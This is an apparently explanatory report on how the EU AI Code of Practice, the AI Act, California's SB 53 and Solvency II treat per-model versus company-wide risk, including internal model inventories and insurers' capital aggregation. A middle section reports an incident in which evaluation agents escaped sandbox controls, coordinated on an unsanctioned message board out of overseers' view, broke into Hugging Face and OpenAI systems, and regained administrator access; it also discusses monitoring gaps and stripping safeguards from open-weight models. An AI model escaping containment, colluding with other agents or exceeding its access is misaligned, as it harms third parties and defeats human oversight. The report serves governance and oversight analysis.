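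The same words also fit a single-model reading. Measure 4.1 pairs the overall risk with "each identified systemic risk", and the developer identifies those risks for one model. The overall risk is therefore most naturally read as that model's total risk from weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and anything else on its list. The plural in the glossary may mean each of the developer's models in turn.

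The surrounding text favours the single-model reading more clearly. Commitment 4, which introduces the measure, concerns the risks from "the model". Measure 4.2 lets the developer proceed only if that model's risks are acceptable, and the Model Report must justify accepting them. If the overall risk covered the portfolio, one would expect the Code to say which model a developer should withdraw when five are acceptable separately but not together, and it does not. The European Commission's guidelines also describe risk assessment as a duty developers have for each model.

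The strongest argument for the portfolio reading comes from the Code's purpose. Its recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and stress this approach because AI changes so quickly. A cyberattack can harm people just as much when the attackers use two models as when they use one, so a rule that ignores combined use misses some of the risk it is meant to reduce.

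But the text limits how far a purposive reading can go, and *effet utile* does not require the wider reading. The word "overall" already has an effect within a single model, because it requires a developer to consider the model's risks together before approving it, even if each risk falls just below its own limit. Proportionality also makes it harder to read a large new duty into two words.

The single-model reading is therefore better, although a developer cannot judge a model in isolation, because Appendix 1.3 makes interactions with other models a possible source of risk. But a developer that considered those interactions and judged each model's overall risk, without ever assessing the total, could reasonably claim to have followed Measure 4.1. In a statement published with the Code by the Future of Life Institute, the drafting chairs recommended regular reviews of the text, for example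 every two years, and such a review could settle the question with one sentence.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 sets out when a model counts as similarly safe or safer, which gives its developer lighter duties. The rule applies separately to each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

The comparison starts from a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes for any model the developer built itself, and must have no other reason to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

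The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which harm could occur.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests), apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
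3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to suspect such an increase.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for gaps in its knowledge and errors in measurement.

When a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer must still do most of its own work, including writing a Model Report that explains how the new model and the reference model meet the conditions. But it does not have to hire independent evaluators to test the model for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to do so after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update.

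The public may also see less about a similarly safe model, because Measure 10.2 does not require a public summary of its Model Report. Where the measure does require one, the summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an outline can be useful, but it describes a company's practices rather than one model's results.

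A series of small increases could weaken the rule. Suppose model A passes a full assessment with a benchmark score of 60. The developer releases model B with a score of 62, treats the difference as minor and classes B as similarly safe. If B can serve as the reference for model C, with 64, and C for model D, with 66, the developer could reach 70 in five steps without any independent evaluator testing a model after A. Requiring every model to be compared with A would make the developer justify the whole ten-point increase.

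Whether B can serve as a reference depends on what counts as having "completed" the full assessment. Under Appendix 2, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that the similarly safe model skipped. This suggests that B's assessment was incomplete, in which case B cannot be a reference.

A developer could fairly reply that B did complete the process. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment before any model goes on the market, and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for that assessment. B was assessed under those rules with an acceptable result, and it has a Model Report. The Code also doesn't expressly exclude a similarly safe model from becoming a reference.

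The stricter interpretation serves the Code's purpose better, since a developer could still raise the baseline by putting a model through the whole process, including outside evaluation. Even on the looser interpretation, the third condition and the safety margin should stop a developer that notices the drift. But they work only if the developer compares the latest model with A, which the looser interpretation does not require.

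Marginal-risk clauses rely on a related kind of comparison, typically letting a developer relax its safeguards because other companies' models already pose a similar risk. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This position does not settle the question about reference models, but it suggests that a developer relying on a long chain of comparisons would have to defend that chain.

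The older route to reference status requires even less checking, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared needs no full assessment or Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code gives the chairs' examples of the most advanced models in July 2025, which were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all already on the market. A small model released today might qualify by matching one of them, but a new flagship would not because it would score far higher.

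The comparison does not account for the number of models. If a developer releases ten models, each exactly as safe as A, all ten can qualify, although together they may reach far more people than A did. Under the Code, wider reach can increase a risk, and the number of users is a possible source of risk. Monitoring after release might reveal this wider reach. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said at the July meeting that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, and that the analysis can feed into the risk assessment. But the developer monitors each model for that model's own risk.

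### A developer with four models

A fictional developer has a flagship model, a version of it for law firms, a small model and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The number of reports it must produce depends mostly on how it made the models.

| Model | How the developer made it | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Large pre-training run of 2 × 10^26 operations | Its own |
| Law-firm version | Further training of the flagship on legal documents | Covered by the flagship's report |
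| Small model | Distillation from the flagship | Covered by the flagship's report if it is part of the same model; its own if it is separate and carries systemic risk; otherwise none |
| Open-weight model | Separate pre-training run of 3 × 10^25 operations | Its own |

The developer therefore probably has to write two reports, or three if the small model is separate and above the threshold. It could write just one if readers could not understand the models' assessments separately. A small model that is separate and below the threshold would have no report of its own, and might appear only in the flagship's report, as a model the flagship helped to train.

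If the legal training for the law-firm version materially changes what the flagship can do, and so undermines the case for accepting its risks, the developer must still complete a new full assessment and update the report before release. Other versions may need only the lighter tests that the developer runs at points set in its Framework.

The developer cannot easily use the flagship as the safe reference for the open-weight model, even if the open-weight model scores lower on every benchmark. The developer can block requests to the flagship on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the open-weight model can try to train its safeguards away. The third condition covers this sort of difference. A free licence does not help either, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

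A company that modifies the open-weight model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than 10^25 operations to do so. Removing the safeguards would take far fewer. The developer's report must therefore cover the removal of safeguards, and the Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how the developer releases the model.

Releasing the open-weight model can reduce the developer's duties for another model. The Code's security commitment, which protects models against theft and unauthorised access, does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public. If the open-weight model is more capable than the small one, the developer no longer has to protect the small one under that commitment. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. But neither Model Report has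 to examine the two models together.

Per-model reports can also miss the risk from people combining models. A criminal group could use the flagship for the ordinary parts of a cyberattack, such as summarising manuals and writing harmless code, and use the open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, for the steps the flagship refuses. Both models' reports might mention that attackers have other AI tools, but neither has to include an estimate of how likely or damaging the attack becomes when the group has both models.

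The reports also do not have to identify a weakness that all four models share. If the developer trained them to refuse dangerous requests with the same set of examples, one newly discovered trick might work on all of them on the same day. Each report must describe the limits of its own model's safeguards, but none has to add up the users who could exploit the trick or state whether the developer would accept the risk of all four failing together.

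## Counting models used inside the company

A developer's strongest model is often not yet available to customers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. He also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which estimated that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

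A Model Report is due only before a developer places a model on the market, so it may come after months of internal use, and a model the developer never sells may never have one. Staff may still use such a model to write code, run experiments, test other models and help train its successor. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on Gemini models, has made the company's data centres more efficient and improved the training of Gemini models.

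Insurers have less trouble with this step because an ORSA starts from the company, so the claims department belongs in the assessment even though it is not a product. An assessment that starts from products on sale has no obvious place for internal work.

### What the AI Act counts as placing on the market

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Act also uses the term "putting into service", which includes supplying something for the company's own use in the EU. But Article 2(1)(a), which brings developers within the Act's scope, applies that term only to AI systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it. Read alone, that provision covers a company's internal chatbot but not the model inside it.

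Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, complicates this reading with five statements:

- The duties for general-purpose models apply once the developer has placed the model on the market.
- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a model that the developer uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
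- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses, before release, only for research, development and prototyping.

The exemption for internal processes would probably cover an ordinary unreleased model that sorts a developer's office supply orders. It would not cover a model that screens job applicants, because screening affects their rights, and the developer could hardly claim it for a model that keeps its public chatbot running. The fourth statement appears to remove the exemption entirely for the most capable models, but people could still dispute which obligations are "relevant" before release.

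### The dispute over internal use

In a legal commentary, Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. He gives two main arguments that it covers general-purpose models used inside a company.

One argument relies on a broad meaning of "commercial activity". The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law includes use in a trader's own business. On this view, a developer that lets its European staff use a new model at work has placed it on the market. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, since they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo accepts that the argument would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act treats separately.

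He finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. A model is of little use until the developer gives it tools, access to files and permission to run programs, which makes it part of a system. When staff start using that system, the developer has put it into service, and under the recital the model inside then counts as placed on the market. If this is right, the Model Report is due before the first substantial internal use, not just before public release.

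The argument's weak point is that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service. Pistillo applies the same principle when he rejects a broad reading of another recital, on research. He replies that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on less capable specialised models but not those built on the strongest ones. That is a good reason to prefer his reading, though a court could conclude that legislators chose lighter rules for models.

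The Act's research exemptions also cause dispute. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. An AI developer could describe most of its internal work as research.

Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small laboratory experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop or scale up a product. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour, but not a general model that staff use to improve the next commercial model.

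Other scholars have compared the Act with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. On that comparison, a developer's internal research has a much stronger claim to exemption. The chemicals law seems the better comparison because the AI Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

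A US company whose staff use an unreleased model only in California may not have put it into service "in the Union", and Pistillo says it is unclear how authorities will interpret those words. The case for EU jurisdiction is stronger if the company's European staff use the model. Their use of output from a system running abroad may also be enough for jurisdiction.

### The Code before release

The Code goes further than the Act's market test might suggest. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, so it includes use by the developer's own staff.

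But the duties begin before the documents arrive. Before the full pre-release assessment, the developer may need to run only the lighter tests set out in its Framework. The Code's example triggers for these tests include stages of development, changes in who can use the model, and the computing power used to run it. A careful developer would make first use by staff a trigger, but another could instead run the tests every few months.

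The Model Report must describe past use, but by the time the AI Office receives it, the office can no longer influence the conditions in which staff used the model. The office may never receive a report on a model that the developer does not intend to sell. Signatories adopt the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so whether the Code applies to such a model depends on the dispute over the Act.

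### California's duty to report on internal use

California's law addresses internal use more explicitly. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

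They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing.

This duty does not depend on a release, so a company has to consider its strongest model even if it has no plans to sell it. This also avoids the EU's argument over what counts as the market. The duty refers to a developer's models in the plural, which makes it easy to cover them all in one summary.

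The duty covers only catastrophic risk: broadly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer summarises whatever assessment it made, so a poor assessment will produce a poor summary. The law does not require the developer to list its internal models or to report how many copies are running or which safeguards they share.

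Developers file the summaries confidentially, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. A company that kept to the three-month schedule from January would have sent about three by October 2026, but outsiders cannot check how much of its internal work the summaries cover. The published frameworks show only how a company says it makes its assessments.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's work on unreleased models harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests used agents, which are running copies of a model that carry out tasks using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts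 of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI intended these agents to work separately, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's findings by the company noze, says that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to succeed in their tests and that no person directed them to carry out the attack.

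The attack involved two models. The main one was a research model that a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of comparable scale. Its agents ran with fewer safeguards than the version customers use, because OpenAI wanted to measure the model's full abilities.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Also on 19 July, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access to an OpenAI system using material that earlier agents had left behind.

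Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

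The earlier weeks matter for deciding what a company should count. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message on an earlier board to 12 May and describes agents reaching the internet without permission on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the cybersecurity tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the messages mattered.

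### What a per-model report would have shown

Under the ordinary reading of the market test, the research model that did most of the damage would have had no Model Report. A report on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have covered it mainly as a product. OpenAI's early experiments after the incident suggest that behavior in the product differs greatly from behavior in the test setting. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the test setting.

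A report on the commercial version could therefore have been accurate and still missed the danger. The Code does require the developer to describe how it ran its evaluations and what security protected the model. A thorough report might have described the sandbox and even admitted that safeguards were off during the tests. It would have been much less likely to bring together these conditions:

- **Shared access.** Many research tasks used the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages. The service could reach the internet, although OpenAI had not given the agents internet access themselves.
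- **Patchy monitoring.** OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding by staff, with less attention to research work.
- **Impossible tasks.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board.
- **Traces across runs.** Agents in one test could leave messages and files for agents in another, including agents running a different model.

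Each condition concerned how OpenAI ran its research. A developer could mention the shared service in every model's report without recording that one fault in it would expose all the models. The remedies OpenAI announced also apply across the company, and include a common level of monitoring for research environments, tools to stop tests anywhere in the company, and alignment evaluations of models that only staff use.

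OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, so they could detect July's behaviour and still miss the next failure.

An SB 53 summary would have been a better place to describe these conditions, because it covers internal use whether or not a model is on sale. But the harm to Hugging Face fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, and the developer's assessors never heard about the message board, which an internal team had observed in May.

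Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gap in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They separate checks on a model's abilities from checks on the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and from checks on who makes decisions. They write that outside evaluators mostly examine the models, and that internal use before release gets little of this scrutiny.

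Testing every unreleased version of a model may be impractical because developers change their models so quickly. Access controls and logging change more slowly, so a check on them stays useful for longer. That check does not measure what a model can do, so assessors still need model evaluations to decide how strong the controls should be.

### The steps of an internal inventory

To count internal use, a company needs a list of the models it is running, separate from its list of products. It can build the list of running models in five steps.

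1. **List the models.** Include unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, versions with safeguards removed, and smaller models derived from any of these. Records of computing use are a better starting point than the product catalogue, since even a model without a name needs processors to run.
2. **Record permissions.** For each use, note what the model can read, write and run. Pistillo points to the most sensitive cases, where a model has access to its own weights, its successor's training or the mechanisms that oversee it.
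3. **Count the copies.** Record the highest number running at once, how long they run and whether they can communicate. In OpenAI's tests, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.
4. **Identify shared safeguards.** Give each sandbox, monitor, login and response team its own entry, listing every use that depends on it.
5. **Record what the copies may change.** This includes product code, training data, test results and the safeguards themselves.

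Suppose the fictional developer with a flagship, a law-firm version, a small model and an open-weight model also has an unreleased successor to the flagship. Part of its inventory might look like this:

| Internal use | Model | Copies at peak | Main safeguard | What the copies may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for staff | Flagship | 3,000 | Coding monitor | Product code, after human review |
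| Writing training examples | Flagship | 2,000 | Research sandbox | The small model's training data |
| Cybersecurity tests | Successor, some safeguards off | 600 | Research sandbox | Files inside the tests |
| Research experiments | Successor | 400 | Research sandbox | The next model's training code |
| Reviewing agents' logs | Small model | 500 | Spot checks by staff | Which warnings staff see |

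The safeguard column shows that 3,000 copies of two models depend on one research sandbox. The flagship's Model Report would describe 2,000 of them at most, and the successor has no report yet. The company's plan for a sandbox failure needs to cover all 3,000.

The developer relies on the small model in the last row to spot trouble in every other use, much as five insurers might rely on one small claims company. That row is easy to overlook because customers may regard the small model as the least important product. The developer trained the small model on the flagship's answers. If it learned the flagship's mistakes, it may miss them when it reads the flagship's logs.

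The company should update the entries when a team starts a new use, grants a permission or removes a safeguard. A yearly list would not have helped OpenAI much, since its trouble developed between May and July. The risk team can still save a copy every quarter to see how the numbers have changed.

### Signs of an incomplete inventory

One sign of an incomplete list is finding a model after everyone thinks it has been shut down. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported stopping all work that used the family of research models involved in the incident. They later found another saved version from the same family, which was getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. That version may have done no harm, but a complete list would have included it on 23 July.

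Comparing the inventory with computing records can reveal similar gaps before an incident. If the company used 100,000 processor-hours last week and the listed uses account for only 70,000, someone needs to explain the other 30,000. They may include ordinary data processing or an experiment that nobody entered in the inventory.

An inventory that lists only the models on the price list almost certainly omits saved versions and test models. An entry such as "internal research, various" doesn't show how many copies there are or what permissions they have. When many uses share a login, investigators may struggle to tell which copy took an action, even if the inventory lists every copy.

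A record of permissions can also look complete but be wrong. A list based on OpenAI's settings would have shown many of the agents as having no internet access, even though the service they used could reach the internet. The inventory therefore needs to record indirect routes as well as the access staff meant to grant, and security teams need to test whether the intended limits hold.

Conflicting records between teams are another warning sign. If the research team has logged agents leaving messages for one another and the security team has listed every agent as working alone, the company should resolve the difference before the next test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that investigators should answer after an incident, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active.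 If a company needs weeks to answer those three questions about a test it ran yesterday, its inventory is incomplete.

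## Adding up an insurer's risks

Once an insurer has listed its risks, it has to combine them into one amount of capital. Adding up the amounts for each risk usually overstates the capital needed, because a stock market crash and a record storm season seldom come in the same year. The insurer therefore subtracts a diversification benefit, which reflects the chance that one risk turns out badly while another turns out well. The size of this benefit depends on how closely the risks move together in the worst years, and there are few such years to study.

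### The standard formula

Solvency II's standard formula first sets the capital for each small risk separately and then combines the results in stages. For earthquakes, according to EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024), it starts with 92 zones in France and 9 in Belgium, combines the zones into a figure for each country, and then combines the countries. After several more stages it arrives at five main risks:

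- market risk, from changes in interest rates and the prices of investments;
- counterparty default risk, from reinsurers, banks and others that fail to pay what they owe;
- life, health and non-life underwriting risk, from claims and costs that turn out higher than expected.

The formula combines these five amounts as follows:

Total = √( sum over every i and j of Corr(i,j) × SCR(i) × SCR(j) )

SCR(i) is the capital for risk i alone. Corr(i,j) is the correlation between risks i and j, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely they move together. Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which is the Solvency II directive itself, fixes the correlations:

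| Correlation | Which risks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any risk with itself |
| 0.5 | Counterparty default with non-life |
| 0.25 | Market with each of the other four; counterparty default with life and with health; life with health |
| 0 | Non-life with life and with health |

Suppose an insurer sells only non-life cover and needs €100 million of capital for market risk, €20 million for counterparty default and €80 million for non-life underwriting. The sum counts each pair of different risks twice, for example as market with default and as default with market.

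| Part of the sum | Calculation (€ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |
| Default | 20 × 20 | 400 |
| Non-life | 80 × 80 | 6,400 |
| Market and default | 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 20 | 1,000 |
| Market and non-life | 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 80 | 4,000 |
| Default and non-life | 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 80 | 1,600 |
| Sum | | 23,400 |

The square root of 23,400 is about 153, so the insurer needs €153 million. Simple addition would give €200 million, so the diversification benefit is €47 million, or almost a quarter.

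If the correlation between market and non-life risk were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the sum would rise to 27,400 and the total would rise by €13 million, to about €166 million. If all the correlations between different risks were 0, the total would be €130 million, and if they were all 1, it would be the full €200 million.

The formula then adds operational risk, with no diversification benefit, and makes some adjustments, including a deduction for deferred taxes. With €10 million of operational risk, the insurer would need €163 million before the adjustments. The examples that follow leave out these steps.

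### How supervisors chose the correlations

The square root comes from the rule for combining standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. If losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a one-in-200 loss is always about 2.6 standard deviations, so the same rule works for one-in-200 losses. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European supervisors that preceded EIOPA, noted that the rule is also exact for a somewhat wider family of distributions.

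Insurance losses often fall outside that family. Losses are ordinary in most years and very large in a few, and reinsurance may then cap the largest. CEIOPS gave an example of two independent risks. Expressed in euros, each has losses capped at €20 million, and its one-in-200 loss equals that cap. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives a combined one-in-200 loss of €28 million, but a simulation gives about €34 million.

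The cap explains the difference. Each risk reaches its €20 million cap about one year in 50, much more often than one year in 200, so it is not so rare for one risk to reach the cap while the other has a moderately bad year.

For this reason, CEIOPS did not want to use ordinary measured correlations for the standard formula. It proposed choosing each correlation, ρ, to make the formula's total as close as possible to the true one-in-200 loss. For two risks X and Y with an average loss of zero, that means making this quantity as small as possible, where VaR is the one-in-200 loss:

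| VaR(X + Y)² − VaR(X)² − VaR(Y)² − 2ρ × VaR(X) × VaR(Y) |

In the example, the right value is (34² − 20² − 20²) ÷ (2 × 20 × 20), or 0.445, even though the two risks are unrelated. With a higher cap, it would be negative.

CEIOPS admitted that this method is hard to apply. For most risks, the standard formula doesn't specify the distribution of losses, so nobody can calculate the true combined loss to compare with the formula's. The answer would also differ between insurers, because they buy different reinsurance and hold different investments. The correlations are therefore a compromise meant to suit the average European insurer that uses the formula.

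### Losses that strike together

The main criticism of this approach is that correlations estimated in ordinary years understate how often large losses coincide in extreme ones. The financial crisis was strong evidence for this. CEIOPS observed that share prices, property prices and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) had not been strongly linked in good times. Then, within two years, share and property prices fell and credit spreads widened, and each change made the others worse. A trial of the standard formula before Solvency II took effect had used a correlation of only 0.25 between credit spreads and share prices. After the crisis, CEIOPS set out to revise the correlations within market risk.

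The tendency of extreme losses to occur together is called tail dependence. Suppose an insurer simulates 10,000 years and lists the worst 50 for its investments and the worst 50 for its claims. If the two risks are independent, the lists share only 0.25 years on average, so usually no year appears on both. If the risks always move together, all 50 years match. Two simulations can have the same correlation between investment losses and claims over all 10,000 years and still differ greatly in how many years appear on both lists.

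The standard formula has some protection against this. EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014) acknowledges that many insurance risks have tail dependence and skewed distributions, and explains that the correlations are meant to reflect how risks behave in extreme conditions. The formula's correlation of 0.25 may therefore be deliberately higher than a correlation of 0.1 measured in calm years, so the gap alone does not show an error.

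The criticism is still reasonable, because it is hard to show that 0.25 is high enough. Frezal objected that there are no 200 comparable years of losses to count, and this is an even bigger problem for pairs of risks, because two independent one-in-200 losses would occur in the same year only once in 40,000 years. The formula's correlations may well be cautious for many insurers but too low for one whose customers and investments all depend on the same local economy.

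### Copulas and shared causes

Insurers whose supervisors have approved their internal models can replace the formula's square root with their own method. Many use copulas, functions that combine the separate distributions of several risks into one joint distribution. This lets an insurer model the size of each risk separately from how the risks move together.

The choice of copula largely determines what happens in the worst years:

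- A Gaussian copula can reproduce the result of the standard formula's method, and does not let the insurer add extra dependence in extreme years.
- A Student copula can make extreme results more likely to coincide, but treats very good years and very bad years alike.
- A Clayton copula can also model tail dependence, and can do so on one side only, for example for large losses but not for large gains.

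Another approach is to model the causes that risks share. If inflation raises the cost of both car repairs and building work, an insurer can simulate inflation once and apply the result to both lines of business. The model then produces the correlation between them, so the insurer doesn't have to guess it.

This approach can also capture cases where two events together cost more than the sum of their separate costs. For example, a storm might cost an insurer €60 million, of which its reinsurer pays €40 million, leaving the insurer with a loss of €20 million. If the reinsurer failed in a quiet year, replacing the cover might cost €5 million. If it failed just after the storm, the insurer would lose €65 million, rather than the €25 million the two losses add up to separately. A model that calculates the two risks separately and combines them at the end misses the extra €40 million, so insurers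 with such models raise the correlation between the risks or add a separate amount to compensate.

Evidence is scarce whichever of these methods an insurer uses. The insurer still has to choose the copula and estimate its strength from the same few extreme years, often using expert judgement. EU rules for internal models require insurers to account for any lack of diversification in extreme scenarios and to justify their assumptions with evidence. Supervisors must be satisfied with the method before an insurer can claim the diversification benefit.

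### How much the choice of model matters

EIOPA tested how much the modelling of these links affects the capital that insurers hold. Its study used data from the end of 2019, and its second phase covered 99 individual insurers and 10 groups. In the most useful test, EIOPA kept the size and shape of one insurer's risks, swapped in similar insurers' assumptions about how those risks move together, and recalculated the insurer's capital requirement each time.

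For life insurers and insurance groups, the different assumptions changed the requirement by 15–20% on average. For a requirement of €153 million, that would be about €23–31 million, roughly twice the effect of raising the market and non-life correlation to 0.5. Reinsurers showed the smallest differences and generally had higher diversification benefits between their main risks than other insurers.

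These figures are approximate. EIOPA had to regroup the insurers' risks into standard categories and leave out some interactions between risks that matter a lot for some companies. Some insurers could be compared with only one other company. For non-life insurers, the test treated non-life risk as a single block, which may explain why their results varied less. EIOPA did check whether members of the same group, which often share a method, got consistent results, and they did in 14 of 17 groups.

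The study does not show which insurers were right, because a large diversification benefit may come from a good spread of business or from optimistic assumptions. To find cases worth a closer look, EIOPA flagged insurers whose simulations contained no years in which two risks each had a result worse than 98% of their simulated results. In 10,000 simulated years, two independent risks should do this about four times. If it never happens, the model may be making extreme results in both risks less likely to coincide than they would be if the risks were independent.

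National supervisors investigated the unusual results and explained most of them by the insurer's business, its modelling choices or the study's assumptions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same authorities had often approved the models. One supervisor's use of the analysis led to a minor model change. EIOPA recommended repeating the exercise, and its *Study on Diversification in Internal Models (Second Edition)* (2025) set a deadline of 30 September 2025 for insurers to submit new data.

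### Checking the total in the ORSA

An insurer that uses the standard formula must compare the formula's assumptions with its own risks in its ORSA, and EIOPA lists the correlations among those assumptions. The insurer can begin with a written analysis and needs to calculate the difference only if it looks significant.

Suppose the insurer in the example sells trade credit insurance, which pays businesses when their customers don't pay them, and invests heavily in corporate bonds. In a recession, more companies would fail to pay their bills and their bonds would lose value. The insurer might reasonably decide that 0.5 is a better correlation between market and non-life risk than 0.25. It could then estimate its overall solvency needs at €166 million, while its SCR stays at €153 million.

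If the difference is significant, the insurer has to consider how to respond. It could change its business to fit the formula better, apply to use some of its own figures where the law allows, develop an internal model for all or some of its risks, or take less risk. In this case, replacing some of the corporate bonds with government bonds would reduce both the market risk and its link to the claims.

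EIOPA also expects the insurer to record how it set any links between risks and how it dealt with uncertainty in its data. The insurer may report its solvency needs as a range, which makes sense when one uncertain correlation changes the total by €13 million. A board that sees "€153–166 million" can ask what the range depends on, whereas it might accept €153 million without question.

The ORSA must also deal with risks that have no figure in the formula. EIOPA's 2014 paper gives several reasons for leaving a risk out: it may matter only to some companies, there may be too little data on it, or good risk management may be a better response than holding capital. Inflation, for example, has no separate figure. The formula includes higher inflation in some life and health expenses, and elsewhere only assumes that other figures cover it.

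An insurer may estimate such a risk from a scenario or use its judgement, as long as it can explain its reasoning. How it then includes the estimate in the total can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose the insurer thinks damage to its reputation could cost €8 million. Simply adding this to the €153 million total gives €161 million. If the insurer instead puts the €8 million under the square root with a correlation of 0, the total rises by only about €0.2 million.

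Simple addition often makes more sense here because reputational damage tends to follow other losses. Customers are likely to leave because the insurer was slow to pay claims after a storm, so the €8 million loss would come in an already bad year.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test estimates what one particular event would cost the whole company, without relying on correlations between risks. EIOPA expects insurers to run stress tests regularly as part of their business and capital planning, and their board-approved ORSA policy must state how and how often they do so.

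Suppose the example insurer has own funds of €230 million and tests itself against a recession with high inflation. Its investments lose €90 million, higher repair costs and more bad debts add €60 million to claims, and a reinsurer fails, costing €20 million. None of these losses is larger than the capital the formula requires for that risk alone. Together they come to €170 million, €17 million more than the formula's total, because the scenario assumes they all happen at once.

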